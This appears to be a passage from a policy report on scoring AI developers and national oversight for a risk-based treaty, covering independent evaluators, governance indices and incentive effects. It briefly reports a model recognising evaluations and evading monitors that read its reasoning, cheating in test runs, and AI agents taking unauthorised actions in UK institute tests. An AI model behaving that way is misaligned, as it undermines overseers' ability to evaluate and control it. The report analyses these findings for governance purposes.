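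Public information leaves out much of what matters. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it had to assume that official company reports were truthful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes a partial solution. The company had begun to give a team from the evaluator METR employee-like access, so that METR could publish conclusions based on information that Anthropic would not release itself.

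METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That question concerns the pace of capability gains rather than safety practice, but an inspector of safeguards would need similar access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment from the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

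Outsiders cannot check most of the basis for that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

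A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A treaty body would find it harder to get the full version than a committee of a friendly parliament, because some of its members would be governments whose companies compete with Anthropic. China would be unlikely to accept lighter duties for the United States based on evidence that Chinese officials are not allowed to see.

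While access remains voluntary, companies can also refuse it altogether. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic tops both rankings, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee that inspectors will see a company's next model. A treaty could treat refusal as a reason to withhold credit, which would at least penalize secrecy.

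Better access would not solve the problem that models can recognise tests and may behave better in them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had already acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra's system card that test recognition limits what its alignment results show.

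A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly distort its score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in the Gray Swan results described earlier, at 0.8 per cent of runs. Suppose it recognised nine in ten of those runs as tests and never cheated in them. All the cheating would then have come from the remaining tenth, and its rate in ordinary use would be 8 per cent, the same as the measured rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Nobody has published the share of tests it recognises, so the correction needed could be negligible or very large. Deducting marks for recognition would not help much, because it would penalise OpenAI for reporting the problem and favour developers that never looked for it.

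Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader criticism of plans to have outsiders audit AI companies. No settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the published tests. Auditors can verify only claims that are specific enough to be false, so when companies make no such claims, auditors have to give an opinion instead.

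METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports are examples of such opinions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the next report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two parties with much of the same private evidence could thus agree on the level of risk and still differ on whether a warning had been due. If a treaty had tied duties to the threshold, someone would have had to settle that question.

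Judgement affects the company scores as well. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of reports can therefore count as missing evidence or as a mildly good sign. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a state could not find out how much the reviewers disagreed. Even if all seven had graded every domain, a company's overall score would rise by about 0.02 if one reviewer raised one grade by a full letter. That is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but far less than the 0.96 gap between OpenAI and Meta.

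### From company scores to a national score

A treaty assigns duties to states, so a treaty body would have to combine the scores of each state's companies. It could take a plain average, weight each company by its compute, or use the lowest score. The table below applies all three to the American and Chinese companies in the index. It counts London-based Google DeepMind as American because its parent company is. The index has no compute figures, so the two weighted rows are illustrations that assume one company has half the state's compute and the others share the rest equally.

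| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.78 | 0.74 |
| Weighted, highest scorer has half the compute | 2.11 | 0.78 |
| Weighted, lowest scorer has half the compute | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Worst developer | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The United States leads in every row, but its lead shrinks from 1.04 points on the plain average to 0.18 on the worst developer's score. If a treaty body again used the share of the maximum score as m, plain averages would remove 41 per cent of American gross risk and 17 per cent of China's, while worst-developer scores would remove 15 and 11 per cent. If gross risk were 100 units for the United States and 80 for China, the choice of method would decide which country carried the heavier duties, because China would have the higher net risk under plain averages (66 to 59) and the United States under worst-developer scores (85 to 71).

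Of the three, the weighted average fits the formula R = E × h × (1 − m). If each company's net risk is its compute multiplied by h and by one minus its own m, the state's total is correct only when the national m is weighted by compute. A plain average can be badly wrong. Suppose h is 1, and a state has a careless developer with 95 units of compute and an m of 0.2, and a careful start-up with 5 units and an m of 0.8. The plain average is 0.5, which gives a net risk of 50, but adding up the two companies gives 77. A government could improve its plain average just by helping a few small, careful companies to set up.

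The weighted average assumes that risk does not move from one company to another. For misuse this is doubtful, because attackers can choose which model to use. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this objection in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If four of a state's developers block an attacker and the fifth does not, the other four may achieve little. On that view, the worst developer's score is the relevant one for misuse, provided that its model is capable enough to be worth using. The argument doesn't apply to loss of control. One company's care does not make an accident at another more likely, so the risks add up and weighting by compute makes more sense.

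The weakest-model argument also counts against national scores for misuse. Attackers can usually choose among models from several countries, so a state whose developers all had excellent safeguards would get a large reduction even though the world's exposure to misuse had hardly fallen.

Worst-developer scoring is also very sensitive to which companies are included. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in the index for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute selected companies. Without DeepSeek, China's worst score would be Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, above xAI's 0.65, and China would rank ahead of the United States. The index also omits Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, whose score might be even lower than DeepSeek's. A treaty would need a fixed capability threshold for inclusion, so that neither a scorer nor a government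 could change the result by adding or removing one company.

The national gap also depends on the kind of evidence. When the letter grades are converted back into points, the American companies average about 1.5 for current harms and the Chinese companies about 1.4. Current harms is the domain closest to conduct, and in it Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C- and Meta a D-. For risk assessment, the American average was about 1.8 and all three Chinese companies failed. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Much of the American lead may therefore reflect how much companies publish. Publishing still has some value, since an inspector cannot verify what nobody discloses, but the lead is weak evidence that American models carry less risk per unit of compute.

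### When a state deserves credit for its companies' care

An accurate national score does not settle whether the state should benefit from it. A company may take a precaution because its own government requires it, because another government requires it, or by choice. If the metric only estimates risk, the reason does not matter and every effective safeguard should count. If the adjustment is also meant to reward states for their actions, only precautions that the state itself requires clearly qualify. These two aims conflict less if the treaty body considers how long each precaution is likely to last, because treaty duties run for years and a government can promise only the precautions it controls.

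Practice required by domestic law has the best claim to be credited to the state, because the state helped to cause it and the company cannot lawfully abandon it when competition intensifies. However, a treaty body could count it twice. Suppose a law obliges developers to use a safeguard that halves a gross risk of 100. The net risk is 50, but the treaty body will record 25 if it halves the figure once for the law and again for the companies' compliance.

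Company scores may already include some credit for state regulation. The institute gave its reviewers an outline of Chinese regulation to help them interpret the evidence, and says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Adding a separate score for China's oversight would then count the same rules twice.

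A voluntary safeguard lowers risk as much as a legally required one while it lasts. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), several companies began to publish safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, before sixteen companies agreed to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ignoring such efforts would overstate the risk from the companies that moved first. But the four weakened pause pledges show how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. One way to allow for this is to multiply m by the chance that the safeguard survives until the next review. A safeguard with an m of 0.5 would count as 0.3 if that chance were 60 per cent, and as 0.45 if a law raised it to 90 per cent. The state would get some credit for its companies' voluntary safeguards and more if it made them binding. The chances would be guesses, but frequent reviews would reduce the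 damage from bad ones.

Foreign law makes it harder to decide which state should get credit for a safeguard, because large developers sell in many countries. Stelling and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that EU rules were part of the reason, though California also has a law on frameworks, and reputation may have mattered too. If a safeguard introduced for Europe protects users everywhere, it lowers the risk from American companies, and the American risk metric should reflect that. The EU could reasonably claim credit for the policy, and a treaty body could give it some recognition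 outside the metric, for example when assessing how well the EU has carried out its duties. But subtracting the same reduction from both parties' risk would count it twice. If a company applies a safeguard only to its European service, the credit should cover only that part of its activity.

Mistral is the hardest case for any rule that credits a state for its laws. It is a French company, and the institute describes the EU as a leader in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral came last of the nine developers. It failed five of the six domains and received a D- in the other. It had pledged at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues checked. If a treaty body rated EU oversight at 0.9 and averaged that with Mistral's share of the maximum score, about 0.08, the adjustment would remove nearly half of Mistral's gross risk.

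Several explanations would soften this result. The evidence ends in June 2026, when some compliance deadlines had not yet passed, so the rules may not have had their full effect. Mistral did not answer the survey, which probably lowered its disclosure score. But poor disclosure cannot fully explain the result, because the institute also reports that Mistral's models performed significantly worse than most others on safety benchmarks. Mistral's gross risk may also be small. The institute includes at least one company from each of three continents, and Mistral is the only European one, so its inclusion does not show that its gross risk is large. With 5 units of gross risk and an m of 0.08, Mistral would contribute 4.6 units of net risk, while a developer with 100 units and Anthropic's m of 0.62 would contribute 38.

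None of these explanations justifies treating the law as a safeguard in its own right. A treaty body could credit a law only to the extent that inspectors find developers doing what it requires, which would leave the EU with almost no reduction for Mistral until the company changed its practice. That outcome would correctly reflect where the risk now lies, though the EU might object that its rules had done more for the safety of American developers than for its own, and that the United States was getting the benefit.

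## Scoring national oversight

A treaty body that credits a law only to the extent that developers follow it would need evidence of what a government does as well as what it has enacted. That evidence ranges from the text of statutes to the number of people harmed. Existing country indices mostly use the evidence that is easiest to collect, such as whether a country has an AI law, a strategy or a safety institute.

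### From rules on paper to harm avoided

Suppose a state passes a law that obliges developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. A score could count four things:

- Rules on paper: the law exists and covers the relevant models.
- Capacity to enforce: a regulator has the powers, staff, expertise and money to check the tests.
- Enforcement carried out: the regulator inspects developers, orders corrections and penalises violations.
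- Harm avoided: people suffer less harm than they would have without the law.

Only harm avoided corresponds to m, the fraction of risk that safeguards remove. Other measures, such as a regulator's powers and inspections, are evidence that m may be above zero, but they don't guarantee it. A regulator may never use its powers, or its inspectors may check paperwork while the models stay as dangerous as before. A regulator that has never fined anyone may oversee compliant companies or may not be looking for violations, so inspections completed and faults corrected are better evidence than the number of fines.

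The gap between rules and capacity is already large. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, looking for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. A checklist of topics would still make most of the jurisdictions look well prepared, because sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas.

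### The main regimes in late 2026

The regimes that matter most for frontier developers differ more in their powers and penalties than in the subjects they cover.

| Regime | Legal force | Means of enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding, with a voluntary code of practice | European Commission, through its AI Office, can fine developers | Since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
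| California's SB 53 | Binding state law | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | Since January 2026 |
| China's linked rules | Binding | Regulators use powers in cybersecurity, data and content law | In stages since 2023 |
| US Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Voluntary | None of its own | Since September 2026 |

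The EU has the most complete set of written rules. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose systemic risk have additional duties. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply. The EU also has a regulator with legal powers, though the system depends on coordination between EU and national bodies and on technical standards that are still incomplete. A 2026 regulation changed the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems. A score based on the 2024 text alone would have given the EU credit for duties that did not yet apply.

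California's SB 53 is narrower and aims more directly at catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest companies must also publish safety frameworks. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found gaps in incident reporting, including no duty to report near misses. Without those reports, regulators have less chance of preventing accidents.

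Legal force alone is a poor measure of national oversight. South Korea's act is binding primary legislation, like the EU's. It has a separate category for high-performance AI, defined partly by the same 10²⁶ threshold, and requires certain foreign providers to appoint a domestic representative. But its maximum fine of about $20,000 would hardly deter a frontier developer, and the government is not imposing fines during the grace period. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no fines for companies at all, but it lets the government request information and publicise non-compliance.

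China had no single AI law by August 2026, when Prabhakar and colleagues closed their review. It had separate rules on synthetic media, generative AI services and content labels, and had added AI provisions to its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026. The generative AI rules require security assessments, so the state can intervene before a public service launches. They also cover content control, but strict content control does not necessarily make a model less useful to someone making bioweapons. These rules have been in force longest of those in the table. However, more information about their enforcement is public in some sectors than in others, so a foreign inspector would struggle to tell strong enforcement from weak.

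The US Joint Commitment is voluntary, so it earns the United States little credit for oversight, though any safeguards that companies adopt because of it could count as developer practice. The country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and its federal policy has proved easy to reverse. The executive order that directed much of the federal work on AI safety was issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025.

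Almost no regime can yet score in the upper part of the scale. The EU's power to fine model developers, SB 53 and the Korean act all took effect in 2026, which is too recent for a long enforcement record or evidence of harm avoided. For now, a score for any of them would mainly measure the regime's rules and capacity.

SB 53 is a state law, and Prabhakar and colleagues exclude subnational law unless an assessment declares otherwise. A US score that followed this default would ignore the law that binds many of the leading developers most directly. A treaty body should instead ask what share of a country's frontier AI activity a law covers, whichever level of government passed it.

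### What the national indices count

Five recent instruments score national AI governance or set out a method for scoring it. None was designed to measure how much a state's oversight reduces risk.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to this report's subject. A team led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences scored 40 countries in six areas: cybersecurity and AI incidents, safety institutes, laws and frameworks, safety research, international participation, and planning for existential risk. Most of the evidence is about whether something exists. For example, the index credits Argentina with a national AI safety institution because it has an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, but the listing for that unit links to a government announcement about fighting cybercrime. The team measured international participation by counting declarations signed and meetings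 attended by governments, companies and academics.

The existential risk category also mixes oversight with company practice. Government planning accounts for 60 per cent of the category, and every country scored zero on that part. The other 40 per cent comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 company grades, with Google DeepMind's D counted towards Britain's score. A treaty body that combined this index with a separate company score would therefore count the same grades twice. It would also credit Britain for Google DeepMind, which could instead be counted under the United States because its parent company is American.

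In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) also present a broader index, with 43 indicators in four equally weighted pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The instruments pillar records whether a country has a strategy, a governance body, standards and laws. A general AI law in force earns 100 points, a draft earns 50 and anything less earns nothing, regardless of what the law requires. South Korea received 50 because its act had passed but not taken effect.

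Even this simple rule was hard to apply. The AGILE team attributed the United States' fall from first place to second, behind China, partly to the repeal of its executive order on AI safety. Yet the methodology cites the United States as a country that earns the full 100 points for having a comprehensive AI law in force.

The "Effectiveness" pillar of the AGILE Index has little to do with preventing harm. It covers public trust in AI, the share of women among researchers, internet use by older people, and the number of influential open models and datasets a country releases. A country could therefore gain points for releasing open models, even though users can remove the models' safeguards.

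The Global Index on Responsible AI covers the most countries, at 135. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired a local expert in each country to gather evidence. The index has 17 indicators for government policy, five for the work of civil society organisations and 15 for enabling conditions (*Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2026). They feed into five equally weighted dimensions: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. A country also loses points for unacceptable-risk AI systems.

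This index checks for signs that rules are being implemented, such as budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring, as well as for the rules themselves. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a framework was active. The methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index does not directly assess whether measures achieve their aims. Most of the index's subjects, such as workers' rights and the use of algorithms in welfare systems, concern harm within a country rather than risks to other countries. Its evidence ends in September 2025, before SB 53 and South Korea's act took effect.

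The fourth index is the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, produced by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. It covers 40 economies with 37 indicators in four equally weighted dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Of the indicators listed in the full Chinese report, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, only three directly concern whether AI is trustworthy: the number of AI incidents, the development of governance tools and the maturity of government oversight. Together they make up an eighth of the total score. The others include supercomputers, AI patents, renewable energy capacity and telecommunications finance for poorer countries.

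The centre has a stake in the result. According to *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), a news article on its website, China's central government and the Shanghai authorities back the centre's work. The full report presents the findings as evidence for a Chinese approach to AI governance. The backing did not guarantee China first place, as it ranked second to the United States, but few rival governments would let a body backed by the Chinese state set their duties.

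Prabhakar and colleagues offer a method for scoring national oversight but do not rank countries. An evaluator lists all official instruments in force on a chosen date and scores them from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) against 25 criteria in five categories. The evaluator must cite the provision behind each score. If the evaluator searches but cannot establish whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1, so a government does not lose points because its documents are hard to find or translate. Two people should score each country independently and publish how far they agreed.

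This method is the most auditable of the five, and a treaty body could adopt much of its procedure. It scores a rule's detail separately from its legal force. On legal force alone, the EU and South Korea would each receive a 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would receive a 2. However, the method is deliberately limited to policy design and readiness, and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes. The default weights are also wrong for this purpose, because serious AI risk makes up a fifth of the total, as much as innovation and economic benefit, and enforceability makes up only a thirtieth.

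### The same countries on different indices

The table shows how three of the indices score five of the countries they cover.

| Country | Global Index for AI Safety | Global Index on Responsible AI | Fudan index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 | 53.3 | 77.5 |
| China | 72.7 | 43.6 | 71.4 |
| Japan | 66.6 | 55.7 | 45.2 |
| Canada | 60.1 | 55.2 | 53.3 |
| France | 54.5 | 70.3 | 57.6 |

The Global Index for AI Safety and the Global Index on Responsible AI rank countries differently because they measure different things. Among the five countries, France is last on safety and first on responsible AI, while China is second on safety and last on responsible AI. The difference is most extreme for Norway, which leads the world on responsible AI with 74.7 points but ranks 28th of 40 on safety with 22.8. The company rankings in the previous section differed in the size of the gaps but put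 the companies in largely the same order.

The treatment of EU law may explain part of the difference. The *Global Index for AI Safety* found AI safety instruments in 17 of its 40 countries. It cannot have credited the AI Act to all 13 EU members in the index, because the eight non-EU countries it names as having such instruments would bring the total to at least 21. The AGILE Index, from the same team, gives full marks to countries covered by a regional law. Whether an index counts EU law as national law can therefore change the ranking of about a third of its countries.

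If a treaty body treated each score out of 100 as a percentage reduction in risk, the choice of index would matter more than most changes in policy. The earlier illustrative gross risks were 100 units for the United States and 80 for China. Scores from the Global Index for AI Safety would reduce these to 24 and 22, while scores from the Global Index on Responsible AI would reduce them to 47 and 45. Switching from the first index to the second would therefore roughly double both countries' recorded risk, even if their laws, companies and models stayed the same.

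Using the Fudan index would give the United States a net risk of 22.5 units and China 22.9, which reverses their order. This happens because the index includes capability, on which the United States scored 95.9, the highest of any country. On responsibility, it scored 77.2, slightly behind China's 78.0 and France's 79.7. Using responsibility alone would give the United States 22.8 units and China 17.6, so the United States would again have the higher net risk.

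Counting capability as good governance is a basic flaw in an index used for safety adjustment. Capability is already in E, the base measure, so m would rise as E rises. If a state scores 50, a 40-point gain on a capability dimension that makes up a quarter of the total would add 10 points to its overall score and cut its recorded risk by a fifth, with no new safeguard.

Wealth also raises scores, though this is not always a distortion. In the AGILE Index, high-income countries averaged 48 points for AI development and 58 for governance instruments, compared with 24 and 38 for middle-income countries. The two groups scored similarly on the other two pillars. Averaging all four pillars gives 55 points for high-income countries and 45 for middle-income countries. Leaving out AI development would reduce that ten-point gap to about five. Zeng and colleagues also found that total scores generally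 rose with GDP per person, with some exceptions.

Countries in the Global North averaged 55 points on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and those in the Global South averaged 27. Part of this gap reflects real differences in oversight. Inspectors and testing laboratories cost money, and 78 per cent of framework cases in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. Another part may reflect differences in how much governments publish, because the index relies on public evidence. A treaty body could justify counting a well-funded regulator towards a country's score, but not data centres or patents. Whether this would be fair to poorer states is a separate question.

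### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Public health provides the best-known test of whether national safety scores predict outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. COVID-19 arrived within months, and both countries suffered heavy losses.

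Early comparisons with pandemic outcomes did not support the index. One was *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries* (Abbey et al., 2020). But early figures on cases and deaths had two serious defects. Countries that tested widely found more infections, so good surveillance looked like failure. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more deadly for older people.

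*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) addressed both problems by using modelled estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusting for age and other factors. Age structure alone explained about 47 per cent of the variation in the share of infected people who died. After the adjustments, preparedness indices still had no meaningful association with infection or fatality rates, but infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

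Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality, which is the number of deaths above what would normally occur and so includes COVID-19 deaths that officials never recorded. The researchers compared each country's excess deaths with the number expected for a population with its age structure, and controlled for income in a regression. The coefficient was −0.21 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

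That finding held with death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which relied more on reported deaths. The team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. Their work shows that the early studies were too quick to dismiss the index, but it does not establish the ratio between the risk faced by a country scoring 80 and that faced by one scoring 40, which a treaty body would need to set m.

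### Aviation audits and accident rates

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits states' safety oversight and scores it on a scale much like the one at the start of this section. Its auditors look at eight elements. Five are foundations: primary legislation, operating regulations, the regulator's structure, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover practice: licensing and certification, surveillance of operators, and the correction of safety problems. A state's score is the percentage of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. Because auditors examine records and can visit regulators, the score covers capacity and enforcement much better than any of the AI indices does.

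Aviation also has plenty of outcome data. ICAO recorded 95 accidents in scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures. Data pooled over many states and years are enough to compare accident rates between groups with high and low audit scores, but one state's data are rarely enough to judge that state. At the average rate, a country with 200,000 departures a year would have about one accident every two years, and a 60 per cent chance of none in a given year. If its accident rate were twice the average, the chance of a year without an accident would still be 36 per cent.

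Even a clear correlation would need careful interpretation. Wealthier states tend to have newer aircraft and better airports as well as better-funded regulators, so a comparison that ignored wealth would attribute the benefits of better equipment to oversight. An airline from one state may also crash in another, so researchers have to match each accident to the state responsible for supervising the airline. This problem is worse for AI, because people anywhere can use a model once its developer's home state has allowed its release.

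### Why the same test is harder for AI

Catastrophes of the kind that would justify a treaty are too rare to validate scores of national oversight. Suppose ten states host frontier developers, five with strong oversight and five with weak. Each strong state has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each weak state has a 1 per cent chance. Strong oversight would then halve the risk, which is a very large effect. Yet there would be a 47 per cent chance that no state caused a catastrophe in ten years, in which case both groups would have the same record.

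A conventional statistical test would need about 70 catastrophes, or roughly 900 years of data at these rates, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it in reality would be harder than in the example, because developers in just two countries, the United States and China, build most of the most capable models. No regression can separate the effect of oversight from everything else that differs between two countries. The technology would also change many times while the data were being collected.

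Smaller incidents are more common, but current counts are unreliable. The OECD's monitor recorded 7,979 incidents in the first ten months of 2024, according to the Global Index for AI Safety, while the AI Incident Database recorded 233 for the whole year. A country's count also depends on how hard people look for incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests. A country without such an institute would have had no such cases to disclose. Both the Global Index for AI Safety and the Fudan index lower a country's score as its incident count rises, so they risk repeating the error of early COVID-19 comparisons, in which countries that searched harder looked worse.

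It would be more practical to measure whether oversight changes developers' safeguards than to wait to see whether it prevents catastrophes. Evaluators could run the same tests on developers' models before and after a legal duty takes effect, and compare the change with that among developers the law does not cover. They could try this with the EU's new power to fine model developers, although a clean comparison group would be hard to find because most large developers sell in Europe. If Mistral's safeguards improved sharply while those of similar companies outside the law did not, that would be better evidence for crediting EU oversight than any score for the text of the AI Act.

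## What a reduction would do to incentives

An adjustment is meant to reward safer practice with lighter duties, but these would also make it cheaper to build more compute and could change how rivals behave. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

### How the reward would work

Suppose a treaty's duties cost a state $2 million a year for each unit of risk that the treaty body records, and State A has 100 units of gross risk. Without an adjustment, A pays $200 million a year however careful its developers are, and it would have to give up a fifth of its compute to save $40 million. If an adjustment reduces A's recorded risk by a fraction m, A pays $200 million × (1 − m). Raising m from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts that payment from $140 million to $100 million. A saves $40 million and keeps all its compute, so it should be willing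 to spend up to $40 million more each year on making AI safer.

The reward also leaves states and companies free to choose how they reduce risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, makes a similar argument for limits based on assessed risk. Unlike a metric based only on compute, such limits would reward companies for adopting a safer algorithm, even one ten times less efficient, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

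The argument works only if the duties are expensive enough to influence A's decisions. If each unit of recorded risk cost $20,000 instead of $2 million, A would save only $400,000, which might pay for a few engineers. The incentives also depend on how the treaty divides its duties. Suppose states share a fixed total in proportion to net risk, and A's falls from 70 to 50 while State B's stays at 54. B's share of the duties rises from 44 to 52 per cent although nothing in B has changed. That gives B a reason to improve its own safeguards, but also to dispute A's score.

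The state receives the lighter duties, but companies bear much of the cost of safeguards, so governments must also be able to change what developers do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the main options. In its model, audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, and A could pay for them out of its $40 million. AI companies in the model also invest in safety without a regulator, because business customers will pay more for safer AI. If m would have reached 0.4 without the treaty, half of A's saving would reward an improvement that would have happened anyway.

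Finally, the score must reflect real safety, since A will look for the cheapest way to raise it. If real safeguards cost $30 million and paperwork that earns the same score costs $3 million, A gains $10 million from the safeguards and $37 million from the paperwork. AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and warns that a poorly run scheme could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Banks have faced a similar temptation since regulators began letting them use their own risk estimates to set capital requirements.

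### When extra compute cancels the gain

A reduction lowers the duties on each additional unit of compute as well as the total bill. When A's score is 0.3, each unit of compute adds 0.7 units of recorded risk. When the score is 0.5, it adds 0.5, so the duties on it are 29 per cent lower. A may respond by building more. Its total risk falls only if

E₁ / E₀ < (1 − m₀) / (1 − m₁)

where E₀ and m₀ are A's compute and the true effect of its safeguards before the change, and E₁ and m₁ are the values afterwards. If m rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4. Total risk therefore falls only while compute grows by less than 40 per cent.

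The margin is smaller if the score rises more than real safety does. In every row of the table, A starts with 100 units of compute and a net risk of 70, and its score rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

| True m after the change | Compute growth that cancels the gain | True net risk if compute grows by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 60 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 72 |
| 0.3 (improvement only on paper) | 0% | 84 |

The treaty body would record a net risk of 60 in all three cases. If the improvement does not reduce risk in practice, any growth in compute raises the true risk.

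How much A would build depends on the duties' share of the cost of compute and on how strongly demand responds to price. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research finding that a 1 per cent cut in the price of language-model tokens, the units of text that models process, raises their use by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. If demand for compute had an elasticity of 1.1, A's compute would grow by about 3 per cent if duties made up a tenth of its cost, and by about 18 per cent if they made up half.

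Both figures are well below 40 per cent. If the improvement is real, A's net risk would fall from 70 to 52 in the first case and to 59 in the second. If the improvement exists only on paper, net risk would rise to 72 or 83. Real safeguards cost money, which offsets part of the discount. The incentive to expand is therefore strongest when the improvement is fake. These estimates could be too low, because a government that sees AI as a strategic contest may respond more strongly to lighter duties than a customer does to cheaper tokens.

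The response would be much larger if the treaty capped each state's recorded risk. Suppose the cap is 70 and A has already reached it. Once its score rises to 0.5, A may expand to 140 units of compute. At that level, its true risk is still 70 if the improvement is real, but rises to 98 if the improvement is only on paper. Under a binding cap, the adjustment would therefore let A use its safety gains to add compute, leaving the world no safer.

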